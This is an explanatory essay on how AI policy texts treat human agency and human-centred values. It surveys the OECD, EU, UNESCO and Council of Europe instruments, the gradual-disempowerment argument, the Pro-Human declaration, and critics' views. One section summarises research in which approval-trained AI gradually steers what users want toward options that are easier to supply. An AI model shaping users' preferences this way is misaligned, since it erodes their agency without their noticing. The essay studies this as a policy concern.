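# Human Agency and Human-Centred Values as Goals of AI Governance

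## What AI policy documents mean by human agency and human-centred values

Since 2019, governments and international organisations have written the protection of human agency, or of "human-centred values", into most of their main texts on artificial intelligence (AI). One of these texts is the Framework Convention on AI, a treaty opened for signature by the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Article 7 requires every state that joins to "adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" in relation to AI.

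A state could argue that it has kept that promise even in a case that looks like a breach, such as when a welfare office uses an AI system to decide who receives benefits and the people turned down cannot get anyone to reconsider. The words "adopt or maintain" let the state rely on laws it already had. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty confirms this reading, and also allows for guidance, circulars and other non-binding measures. It adds that the treaty is not intended to create new human rights. The state could therefore cite an old data protection act and a circular to its welfare offices as its measures. To show that these fail to respect autonomy, a challenger would need to know what autonomy means here, who owes it to whom, and who decides the matter.

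### The terms

Human agency is people's capacity to form their own aims, choose among real options and affect what happens, alone or together. Autonomy is the part of agency that concerns self-government, which means acting on one's own reasons and values. A prisoner with firm convictions may have plenty of autonomy but hardly any agency, because almost nothing she decides changes what happens to her.

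Policy texts rarely draw this distinction. The treaty's explanatory report comes closer than most. It describes agency as the capacity to form an opinion and act on it, and "influence" as the capacity to affect decisions that others make on a person's behalf. The broad sense of agency covers both. The report defines autonomy as self-determination, which includes making choices without coercion. It adds that, where AI is concerned, autonomy requires that individuals "have control over the use and impact" of the technology in their lives. This is much more than Article 7 itself contains.

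Human dignity is the worth that every person has, or that the law takes every person to have, regardless of ability or usefulness. The drafters treat it as the basis of human rights. Their examples of what would offend it include reducing people to data points and, in some cases, presenting AI systems as human-like.

AI policy documents usually mention dignity and autonomy together, but how the two relate is less settled than this pairing suggests. The treaty's drafters call autonomy one aspect of dignity. An expert group that advised the European Commission considered dignity absolute, so nobody may weigh it against other goods. Yet the group accepted trade-offs between autonomy and the prevention of harm, with predictive policing as its example, according to a set of reading notes titled *European Commission’s Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Together, these positions make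 part of an absolute principle negotiable. A lawyer could probably reconcile them by arguing that only some core of autonomy belongs to dignity, but the difference matters when deciding whether a government may trade some autonomy for safety.

"Human-centred AI" (some texts write "human-centric") is a policy label for AI that serves people's interests and protects their rights and control. Its meaning varies between documents. In October 2026 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly called for a human-centred AI transition, and the headline on the Council's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page pairs that phrase with the protection of workers. In EU law, the label describes a kind of product whose uptake legislators want to promote, as the AI Act's statement of purpose shows.

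Soft law consists of principles, declarations and guidance that no court can directly enforce, while hard law consists of binding rules backed by courts, regulators or penalties. Regulators around the world have mostly responded to AI with soft law, according to the introductory note *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, but the EU chose hard law.

### How the main texts word the promise

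In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It is addressed partly to governments and partly to "AI actors", the organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's life, including those that deploy or operate it. It says AI actors should respect human-centred values, which include equality, dignity, privacy, labour rights and the autonomy of individuals. To that end, they should put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". The text therefore treats agency as one example of a way to protect these values, and autonomy as one of the values themselves.

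The phrase was not in the original 2019 Recommendation, which gave "capacity for human determination" as its example and had "human-centred values" in the heading of the principle. The May 2024 revision changed the example to agency and oversight and moved human-centred values from the heading into the text beneath. It also added a safety provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, and it extended the safeguards to cover misuse and uses that the makers did not intend. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, back the revised principles.

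The European Commission's expert group gave agency a higher rank in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, presented in April 2019 after consultation on a draft drew more than 500 comments. The guidelines have four ethical principles, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary lists respect for human autonomy first. Human agency and oversight is also the first of the seven requirements that the group derived for AI systems. A trial checklist includes questions for developers about this requirement, such as whether a workplace system augments human capabilities and whether there is any safeguard against relying on it too much.

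None of that is binding, but the group saw a role for ethics beyond compliance with enforceable rights. *Algorithmic accountability*, by the digital rights organisation Access Now, quotes the group's argument that ethical reflection can help identify "what we should do rather than what we (currently) can do" with technology.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has the widest membership of these bodies. All 193 member states adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, according to the New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The UNESCO text includes human dignity in the first of its four values and lists "human oversight and determination" sixth among its ten principles. In the preamble, the member states recognise that AI affects the human mind, partly by influencing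 how people think and decide (UNESCO, 2021). One unusually definite line on oversight states that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

The remaining two documents are hard law, and in both the fullest account of agency appears in the part with the least legal force.

Article 7 of the treaty is a single sentence. The detailed definitions are in the explanatory report, which by its own terms is not an authoritative interpretation. The treaty does require each state to give one or more independent bodies the powers and resources to oversee compliance, and to report to a conference of the parties within two years. Where AI leads to human rights violations, people must be able to complain to an authority and have enough information to contest the decision, but only so far as the state's existing international obligations require remedies.

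As of early December 2026, the treaty is not in force, so its Article 7 duty does not yet bind anyone. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and then a wait of about three months, as the Council of Europe explained when Canada and Japan signed. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) reported. In late October, it was still the only signatory recorded as having ratified in the Dutch government's treaty database, where Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists twenty states and the EU as signatories. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed with its ratification on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026).

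The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Its statement of purpose, on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, begins with improving how the internal market works. The Act also aims to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. Article 1 does not mention agency or autonomy. The statement of purpose places no obligations on companies, so they cannot breach it, but it may guide courts in interpreting the rest of the Act.

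Agency does appear in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Recital 1 repeats the "human centric" formula (Council of the European Union, 2024). Recital 27 cites the expert group's seven principles, which it describes as non-binding. It explains human agency and oversight as AI that serves people as a tool, respects their dignity and autonomy, and stays under appropriate human control. The Act's duties, including those on human oversight of high-risk systems, come in later articles, and it also includes rules on market surveillance and enforcement, as the law firm Hannes Snellman sets out. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, so what Article 7 requires of a company in the EU will in practice depend largely on those later articles.

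| Text | What agency is in it | Who must act | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD Recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | A safeguard under a principle; autonomy is one of the values | AI actors and adhering governments | Nobody; it is a political commitment |
| EU expert group's guidelines (2019) | A principle (autonomy) and a voluntary requirement (agency and oversight) | Those who develop, deploy or use AI | Nobody |
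| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | A principle (oversight and determination) | Member states and AI actors | Nobody |
| Council of Europe treaty, Article 7 (2024) | A duty to respect dignity and autonomy | States that ratify | National oversight bodies, once the treaty is in force |
| EU AI Act, Article 1 and Recital 27 (2024) | A goal ("human-centric" AI) and, in the recital, a non-binding principle | Nobody under these passages; companies and public bodies under later articles | Nobody for these passages; regulators for the later articles |

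### Three ideas under one phrase

PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*, a guide from an EU research project, quotes the expert group's two-sentence summary of human agency and oversight. According to the summary, AI systems should support the user's agency, help to bring about a democratic, flourishing and equitable society, foster fundamental rights and allow for human oversight. It contains at least three separate ideas, which also appear throughout the other texts.

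One meaning is that people control AI systems. The OECD's override provision is the clearest example, and the last part of Recital 27 is another. This meaning concerns the relationship between a person and a machine, and engineers can design systems to allow such control.

A separate idea is that AI should serve people's interests. The OECD's first principle is about beneficial outcomes for people and the planet, such as greater human capabilities and smaller inequalities. "Human-centric" in Article 1 of the AI Act also reads most naturally this way, given the wording around it. This idea does not require the people who benefit to decide anything, since a well-designed system or a well-meaning company could in principle make all the decisions for them.

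The treaty goes furthest with the idea that people keep power over their society's direction. A population could lose this power even if every AI system in the country had a working off switch. Article 5 requires states to adopt or maintain measures that seek to protect fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. Article 19 requires them to seek to ensure that important questions about AI get public discussion. The drafters' notion of "influence" reflects the same idea.

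Suppose the welfare office gives each caseworker a button that overrules the system. The caseworker can now control the system, but the applicant may have no more say than before. If the system also pays the right people faster and more accurately than caseworkers used to, it serves applicants' interests, and might serve them better without the button. Voters and their representatives may still have had no part in the decision to introduce it. A minister could therefore be correct to call the scheme human-centred in one sense, and a critic could be correct to deny it in another.

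The OECD's definitions leave the same gap. AI actors should provide a capacity for human agency, and they are a subset of the "stakeholders", who include everyone a system affects. The principle does not specify which stakeholders should have that capacity.

### Three tests for "more than rhetoric"

This promise can be interpreted in so many ways that readers need a standard from outside the documents to judge it. A reasonable standard is that someone can enforce the aim, people can observe when it fails, and it changes decisions even when that means giving up other benefits.

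Without enforcement, keeping the promise depends on goodwill. The OECD acknowledges that its recommendations are not legally binding, and it expects that adherents "will do their best". An applicant has no remedy under the recommendations if their government's efforts fall short.

This is a harsh test for soft law, which often hardens into binding rules. The treaty's drafters took their definition of an AI system from the OECD, and the EU's legislators took the expert group's principles into Recital 27. The article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar case for the treaty, arguing that principles such as dignity and autonomy can guide the development of human rights standards. Soft law can therefore have real influence, but it is the later rule that is enforced, so it matters whether that rule includes agency itself. The expert group's account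 of agency became only a recital, whereas the OECD's definition became an operative article of the treaty.

An enforcer also has to be able to tell when the aim has failed. Article 15 of the treaty requires states to seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and not a human. An inspector could quickly check for such a notice. It is much less obvious what she should look for under Article 7, which requires states to respect autonomy. She might count how often caseworkers overrule the system, or ask applicants whether they understood their options. If nobody can name a result that would count as failure, even a regulator with every legal power has nothing to act on, and a government can declare success regardless of the outcome.

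A rule could pass both of these tests and still demand only what everyone was going to do anyway, so it also matters what people choose when human agency conflicts with their other aims. A company that keeps human reviewers because its customers like them reveals little about its commitment to agency. Its decision to keep or drop them reveals more once they become the most expensive part of the service, or once a rival drops its own reviewers and gets faster. Similarly, Article 1 of the AI Act puts human-centric AI in one sentence with the internal market and innovation, and as long as those aims agree, an observer cannot tell which one legislators are putting first.

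## Arguments for and against making human agency an explicit goal

When human agency conflicts with cost, speed or growth, people who want policy to name it as a goal expect it to lose by default. No single document sets out their whole case, but the main strands fit together roughly like this:

1. Companies and governments steer AI by what they measure, such as cost, speed, accuracy and user satisfaction.
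2. Few of them measure people's agency, so a decision that reduces it seems to cost nothing.
3. AI that does exactly what each user asks would not solve this, because it could still narrow what people want and leave them with less power overall.
4. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation, and AI could remove that need.
5. Such losses could be hard to reverse, because the people who would have to reverse them are the ones losing influence.
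6. Policy should therefore name human agency as a goal and protect it separately from other benefits.

Some advocates also think that being human has worth in itself, but this case does not need that claim.

### Why a value that nobody names might lose

Suppose the welfare office is choosing between two versions of its AI system, only one of which comes with a staffed phone line where applicants can get a decision reopened. The minister's briefing compares the versions on cost, waiting time and error rate, but not on applicants' power to contest a decision. The phone line therefore appears only as an expense, and the office drops it in the next round of cuts. Nobody involved was hostile to agency, but they never had to consider it.

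Naming agency as a goal would at least raise the question, but the office might still close the phone line if nobody can tell when it has missed the goal. A bad measure could also do harm. If the office has to report how many options it gives applicants, it could raise the number by adding useless ones.

The law also protects some values without measuring them, by treating them as limits. A criminal court, for example, holds a fair hearing without first calculating whether it is worth the expense. This part of the case therefore gives good reason to make protections for agency binding, but less reason to expect much from listing agency as an aim.

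### AI that does what each user asks

Many AI safety researchers aim for "intent alignment", meaning AI that does what its user wants. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that people could lose control of their future even if AI were perfectly intent-aligned.

They argue that people form their intentions partly in response to suggestions, including those from AI systems. A system trained to win its user's approval can succeed by finding better answers, but it can also succeed if the user gradually comes to want things that are easier to provide. This can happen without deceit or planning if the training process rewards approval regardless of how it comes about.

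Users may not notice that an AI system is shaping their choices. Psychologists use "sense of agency" for the feeling of being in control of one's actions. According to the theories that Mitelut and colleagues consider best supported, people get this feeling when what happens matches what they expected or intended. The feeling is little evidence of how they came to have the intention. Someone could feel fully in charge of choices that a recommender system has been shaping for years, and so have no reason to complain.

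The three researchers illustrate the problem with simulations of a person who repeatedly chooses among four options with the same average value. In the simplest version, the first option yields 1 unit every time, the second yields 4 units a quarter of the time, the third yields 10 units a tenth of the time, and the fourth yields 100 units a hundredth of the time. The simulated person picks at random. An AI observes 10,000 choices, updates its estimate of each option's value as it goes, and favours the option with the highest current estimate. Averaged over ten runs, it favours the four options 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, although the person is indifferent between them. Irregular rewards make the AI's estimates fluctuate, so some options rank highest more often than others.

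In a later version, the person's own valuation of each option drifts at random. Without an AI, all four options generally stay in use. The researchers then add an AI that recommends what it thinks the person values most, and each recommendation raises that option's value by one two-hundredth of the size of the random drift. Over 10,000 rounds, a single option takes over. The AI's small pushes add up because they go in one direction, while the random ones mostly cancel out, and each rise makes the AI more likely to recommend the same option again. Freezing the AI's estimate of the person's values at the start reduces the effect but does not prevent it. A hard limit on how far the AI may shift an option's value better preserves the choices, though the researchers call this result trivial.

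The mechanism is possible, but its crucial part is built into the simulation, which assumes that a recommendation makes an option more valuable to the person and gives the person no way to get bored, look for variety or switch the adviser off. How strong the effect is outside a simulation is an empirical question. The result is also awkward for advocates of making agency an explicit goal, because the person whose options disappear ends up with more total reward than the person with no AI. Someone who cares only about welfare could see this as a success.

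Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI system is unlikely to work out effects on agency that its task never mentions. They therefore reject the objection that a good assistant would protect its user's agency without instructions, since the user presumably wants to keep it. Their stronger argument is that an AI's actions also affect people other than its user. Suppose a landlord asks an AI to find the highest rents that will keep her flats full. The AI can understand her wishes perfectly, including her wish to keep her own options open, and still leave her tenants with fewer options.

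They propose to protect agency with a formula. Take the goals g₁ to gₖ that are open to a person and good for her, and let f(g) be the value of a goal, which depends on how much it would benefit her and how able she is to achieve it. Her agency at time t is then the sum

Fₜ = f(g₁,ₜ) + f(g₂,ₜ) + … + f(gₖ,ₜ)

and an AI system should choose the action that scores best on its ordinary task plus the agency it leaves people with. As they point out, a plain sum would let a big gain on one goal make up for the complete loss of another. They therefore multiply the new value of any goal that has shrunk by a penalty factor, ζ.

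As written, the penalty fails in the case that prompted it. Suppose a woman has two goals worth 10 each, and an action raises one to 25 and destroys the other. The plain sum rises from 20 to 25, so the action looks good. The penalty multiplies the destroyed goal's value by ζ, but that value is zero, so the total is still 25. Subtracting more than 0.5 for each unit of value she lost would easily fix this by bringing the score below 20. But choosing that amount means deciding how much welfare people should give up to keep a given amount of agency, which is the question in dispute.

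Mitelut and colleagues also want AI systems to do a growing share of these evaluations, because they expect the consequences to become too complex for people to follow. A plan to keep people in control would then depend on AI judgments about how much control people have.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people for work, taxes, military service and everyday cooperation, so they have to keep people at least capable and fairly willing. They think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

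The decline they describe begins with ordinary business decisions. Companies replace workers with AI where it is cheaper or better, and companies that insist on close human oversight lose ground to those that do not. The wage share of the economy, which has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century, then shrinks. As wages shrink, so does consumer spending, which is around 70% of US GDP and gives companies a reason to cater to people.

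Economic changes caused by AI can also weaken citizens' political influence, even if no AI system seeks power. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has less need of an educated and cooperative population, and so less reason to give its citizens a say. Companies enriched by AI can pay to influence policy and public opinion, which makes it harder to use the state to slow these changes.

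At worst, people can no longer afford land, energy or other necessities. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people may get richer while their share of influence declines. For culture, they compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever but remain marginal within modern states. The milder outcome matters for policy because the usual figures on income and growth could look excellent throughout.

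The argument could fail at several points. AI might keep making workers more productive instead of replacing them, as most earlier technology did. Governments might redistribute the gains. Dependence on labour may also matter less than claimed. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Kulveit et al. could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on everybody else, so their example does not show how much influence votes would have in a state that depended on nobody, and no such state exists to study.

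In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes the more general criticism that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse. In these accounts, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but he argues that people have usually opposed technology that threatened them. He expects them to interpret what is happening, organise and push back, possibly long before the most advanced systems arrive.

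Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer "not necessarily", because pressure in one area spreads to the others. But that explains only why resistance would be hard, not how often it would fail, so Jedlička is right that a steady decline is not the only possible future. His criticism weakens the case for naming agency as a goal less, because if organised opposition is what prevents the decline, people need something to organise around.

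### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Some people have already started to make human agency an explicit goal. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, contains 33 principles. Its preamble contrasts AI tools that people can trust and control with a "race to replace" people. According to the institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), participants wrote the text in several in-person workshops, and the coalition then met in New Orleans in late January to ratify it.

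The principles come in five groups. "Keeping Humans in Charge" covers off-switches and the authority to override AI systems, and would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support. "Avoiding Concentration of Power" includes opposition to AI monopolies and bailouts, and a call for democratic support before AI transforms work or civic life. "Protecting the Human Experience" covers children, family bonds, addiction and the labelling of AI-generated content, and would require developers to test chatbots before release for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts.

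The group called "Human Agency and Liberty" is less about agency than its title suggests. It rules out legal personhood for AI, protects free speech and religious practice, and gives people rights over their data. Only its last principle, that AI should empower its users and not enfeeble them, is clearly about what people are able to do. Only one of the 33 principles uses the word "agency". It is in the group on concentrated power, and it forbids AI development that irreversibly limits people's agency over their future. The last group, on company responsibility, is the most legalistic, and includes liability for defects and criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases.

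The endorsers are an unusual mix. They include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. They also include the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. David Krueger and Deger Turan, two of the six people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also signed.

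The coalition's endorsing organisations include some small technology firms but none of the leading AI developers. Their absence probably made agreement easier, but the companies that would have to change the most have made no commitments.

The signatories have also committed themselves to little. They agree with "the spirit" of the principles, so a signature is weak evidence of support for any particular one. The Project Liberty Institute, for example, attached a note that the provisions on liability and competition will need more work. Some principles, such as the off-switch and the labelling rule, are precise enough for a regulator to check, but others, such as "creating authentic value", are too vague to enforce.

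### The poll behind it

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February. Part of the survey presented pairs of opposing statements and asked people which they preferred.

| Subject | Chose the first view | Chose the opposing view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall approach | 80%: AI serves people, humans stay in charge, companies answer for harm | 10%: fast progress, no heavy rules, markets decide |
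| Control | 77%: people decide what to delegate and can stop AI systems | 11%: more independence for AI, for speed and scale |
| Concentration of power | 69%: prevent monopolies and share the benefits | 16%: concentration is natural, so do not punish size |
| Relationships and children | 73%: AI should not replace relationships, and children need extra protection | 15%: AI may be a tutor, coach or companion if users want |
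| Liability | 72%: builders are responsible, with clear safety standards | 15%: focus on real negligence and fraud, with light oversight |

Paired statements have one real advantage. Some respondents will agree with almost anything in an agree-or-disagree survey, and here they had to prefer one view to another. The design can show which of two packages people like better, and whether that differs between groups. Both Harris voters (89%) and Trump voters (73%) chose the first statement on the overall approach. With gaps this wide, sampling error is not a serious worry, even though the stated margin of 4.7 points is larger than the 3.1 or so that a simple random sample of this size would have. (The weighting is the likely reason.)

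The design cannot show why people chose a package. The first statement on the overall approach also included privacy, the protection of children and limits on concentrated power. A parent worried only about teenagers using chatbots would pick it, regardless of her views on human control. The opposing statement described a way of regulating but did not mention what people might gain from it, such as earlier cures or cheaper services.

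The question on control is more useful because it includes a trade-off, but the loss it describes, "speed and scale", is abstract. A harder test would be to ask people whether they would still want a human to decide their benefit claim if the decision took ten weeks instead of one, and then vary the number of weeks to see when they change their minds.

In one sense, responses to the question on relationships count against agency. Most respondents preferred protecting users to the opposing view, which allows AI companions "if users want". That preference may be wise, especially for children, but it puts people's interests ahead of their choices.

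The institute had a position to promote, and it is spending up to $8 million on an advertising campaign about AI. Its two accounts of the results also differ slightly. Hardin gives 83% agreement for the most popular principle and 77% for the next, while the Future of Life Institute's page on the poll lists one principle at 85% and two at 83%. These are reasons not to read the percentages as a measure of how much Americans would give up for human control, though they don't cast doubt on the direction of the results.

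### The European advisers' statement

On 16 November 2026, two European Commission advisory groups, one on science and one on ethics, published a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism). DG Humana, a small American nonprofit, writes in its commentary *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) that the Commission described the joint format as unusual.

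The advisers think traditional guard rails are no longer enough. They want the EU to enforce the AI Act and its other laws without weakening them under outside pressure, and to update regulation as the technology changes. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems without relying on the companies and non-European actors that develop them. Their other proposals include continuous monitoring, incident reporting and learning from near misses.

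They would let lower-risk uses of AI go faster, but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. This is more selective than the general slowdown in AI development that others call for.

Human agency appears in the statement's title and at the end of its abstract, where it is last in a list of things to safeguard, after security, fundamental rights and democratic accountability. DG Humana asks whose agency the advisers mean, a question the OECD's principle also leaves open.

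The advisers' most practical contribution to human agency may be the criterion "difficult to reverse", although it does not mention agency. It is the right criterion if the fear is that people will lose influence and be unable to get it back, and officials can apply it. Before a welfare office adopts an AI system, for example, it can work out how long it would take to return to the old procedure and whether anyone who knows that procedure will still work there.

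### If AI decides better than people do

Welfare-first critics think that policy should aim at people's health, safety and income, and insist on human choice only where it helps achieve them. Suppose an AI system misses 2 in every 100 cancers on medical scans, and doctors with the power to overrule it miss 4. Among 1,000 people with cancer, giving doctors the final say means 20 more missed cases. A regulator who requires this in the name of human agency should be willing to explain it to those 20 patients, most of whom would surely have chosen the machine if asked. People also use their agency when they choose to rely on something more accurate than themselves, as they do when they board a plane.

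Advocates can accept most of this. The Future of Life Institute's first principle is that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". A health service that openly adopts the scanner, publishes its error rates and can drop it next year has made such a choice. Advocates worry that the service will lose the ability to drop it. Once the service has let its radiologists go, patients depend on whoever runs the system to keep caring about the error rate. Relative disempowerment is the same situation on a larger scale, in which people live well for as long as systems they cannot influence keep providing for them.

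Someone also has to define "better". That is fairly easy for missed cancers, but the people designing a welfare system have to weigh those it wrongly refuses against those it wrongly pays, and improving its accuracy does not settle how much each error should count.

These replies are good reasons to keep the power to inspect, change and withdraw an AI system, but much weaker reasons to have a human decide every case. Where the AI is more accurate and the people affected want to rely on it, the welfare-first critics have the better argument.

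### More options through innovation

Innovation-first critics can use the advocates' own definition of agency to argue against them. If agency includes having real options, a person who gets a competent tutor, translator or legal adviser for a few dollars a month gains agency. Rules that delay such services or raise their price take options away, mostly from people who could never afford the human version. Those people rarely turn up at public consultations, because nobody knows which services they would have had. Economic growth also expands people's options, since those with more money have more choices. Even Kulveit and colleagues grant that AI can provide mentoring, therapy and teaching on a scale that human providers cannot match.

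Advocates reply that people can have options without having power over them. The company that provides the tutor can change it, raise the price or withdraw it. Most people also pay for their options with wages, so a technology that makes services cheaper but reduces demand for human work could leave them with fewer options in the end.

Much therefore depends on whether AI mostly helps workers or replaces them, and early evidence may not show which. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages in the next few years would be consistent with both this model and the hopes of the innovation-first side.

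Until then, the European advisers' approach to pace would give the innovation-first side much of what it wants. An AI language tutor can reach the market quickly without anyone giving up much control, because dissatisfied users can stop using it. Introducing a system that allocates police patrols just as quickly would take more control away from residents, because they cannot opt out.

### Rights and institutions before ideals

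A third group of critics shares many of the advocates' worries but thinks broad ideals are the wrong tool. Their case appears in the Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter*, a summary of an October 2026 letter from a project on public participation in AI governance. The signatories want AI rules to be based on international human rights law. They ask governments to make those rules through open processes, justify them well, keep them narrow and enforce them with due process. They prefer several overlapping initiatives to one comprehensive treaty and a global regulator.

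The letter's 80 initial endorsers welcome the new attention to AI risk, including from people who run or work for AI companies. But they also object to letting it displace attention to harms that researchers and journalists have documented for years, such as discriminatory outputs, surveillance and the exploitation of data workers. People suffering these harms need a remedy now, and lawyers know how to bring a discrimination claim but would have much less to work with in a claim based on "human agency".

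Institutions may also be easier to agree on than ideals. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compared the letter with three others from the same few months, written by AI company employees, independent evaluators and think-tank researchers. He runs one of the two organisations behind the October letter. Few people signed more than one letter, and the letters' priorities differed, but all four supported independent oversight. The European advisers and the Pro-Human coalition also support it.

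In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also call for institutional reform, starting from different premises. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right about the pace, there is more time to repair courts, agencies and labour law than the disempowerment argument implies.

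The alternative that rights-first critics propose can be hard to enforce. The standards that the Association for Progressive Communications lists for companies include the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, both of which are soft law. Human rights treaties bind states, but some states ignore them.

The advocates' main reply is that rights work best when one person wrongs another, and gradual disempowerment might not involve such a wrong. An employer who replaces staff with AI, a user who lets AI make their decisions, and a political party that takes donations from an AI company may all be acting lawfully. If these choices together leave most people without influence, no individual has an obvious claim against anyone. The Council of Europe's treaty would not fill that gap, because it is not meant to create new rights.

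But advocates of making agency an explicit goal also tend to turn to rights when they have to specify what an AI system should check. Mitelut and colleagues concede that calculating every effect on everyone's future agency would take an extreme amount of computation, and suggest testing an AI's proposed actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical start. So for harms to identifiable people, the two sides would begin with much the same list of rights. They differ over losses of influence that violate nobody's rights. A legislature would need a broader goal, such as human agency, to justify a new rule about those losses.

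## Does being human have an intrinsic value that policy should protect?

Many calls for human-centred AI rest on the claim that being human has worth in itself, though one can argue for human agency as a goal without it. That claim could justify rules that nobody would adopt to get better results. Suppose a legislature decides that only people may rule on appeals against refused disability benefits, even though an AI system decides these appeals more accurately. A supporter might say that every applicant deserves to be heard by a person, that people ought to keep doing the work of judging, or simply that humans should come first. These reasons rest on different ideas about what is valuable, and some support the rule much better than others.

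### What "the value of being human" can mean

Something has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake and not for what it produces. The most familiar claim of this kind about humans is that all people have equal worth, whatever their abilities. Another is that it may be worthwhile for people to work, care for others, make art and govern themselves even when a machine would do these things better. The most controversial claim is that membership of the human species matters in itself, so a human's interests count for more than the same interests in any other being.

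Someone can hold any one of these views without the others. A hospital director can believe all her patients have equal worth and still want robots to do the nursing. Aristotle ranked humans above every other animal but thought some humans were slaves by nature.

Policy texts often move without argument from the claim that all humans have equal worth to the claim that humans have a special status compared with everything else. *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Krištofík, 2026) traces the phrase "human-centric" through the papers of the European Commission's expert group, whose glossary gives human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status". "Inalienable" expresses equal worth, since it means that nobody can lose the status. "Unique" adds a comparison with everything that is not human, which equal worth does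 not need. Elsewhere the group describes this status as one of "primacy in the civil, political, economic and social fields", and a trade union could fairly read primacy in the economic field as a promise about its members' jobs. Few readers would object to "inalienable", so they tend to accept the rest along with it. The Commission's Joint Research Centre later compared the definitions in international and European policy documents and picked the group's glossary entry as the most useful for policymakers.

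"Every person is unique and irreplaceable," Pope Leo XIV said in May 2026, according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. This statement can invite the same faulty inference. A bus driver is irreplaceable to her children, but it doesn't follow that the bus company should keep her on once the bus can drive itself.

### Worth that has no price

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguished price from dignity. Something has a price if an equivalent could replace it, and dignity if it has no equivalent. Kant held that skill and diligence at work have a price. On his view, then, a worker who loses her job to a better machine keeps all of her dignity, even if she loses her income.

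Kant held that dignity comes from autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by moral principles that hold for everyone. This is a stricter sense of autonomy than policy texts use. People who have this capacity set their own ends, and others must never treat them merely as means. An employer may use someone's labour, for example, but may not act as if the worker had no purposes of her own. Kant applied this to any rational being, human or not. His view therefore strongly supports equal worth, but it gives little support to the value of human activities and none to the idea that species matters in itself.

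The religious argument is different because it treats human worth as a gift from God, not the result of any capacity. Pope Leo restated this view in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), an encyclical (papal teaching letter) on "safeguarding the human person" in the time of AI. At its presentation, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's office for doctrine, said that every human being has infinite dignity. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads its office for human development, added that people are always more than their achievements, their data profiles and any technical simulation of them.

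Leo also wants governments and technology leaders to "disarm" AI before it weakens relationships, critical thinking and peace, and he uses the encyclical to warn against the concentration of power in a few companies. Speakers at the launch drew attention to its treatment of inequality and exploited labour, including the mining in poorer countries that supplies minerals for data centres. Earlier Catholic teaching is more explicit about the value of work itself. John Paul II argued in the encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981) that work has value mainly because a person does it, and only secondarily because of the kind of work it is. If he was right, a person's work is not pointless just because a machine's output is better, a stronger claim than Kant would make.

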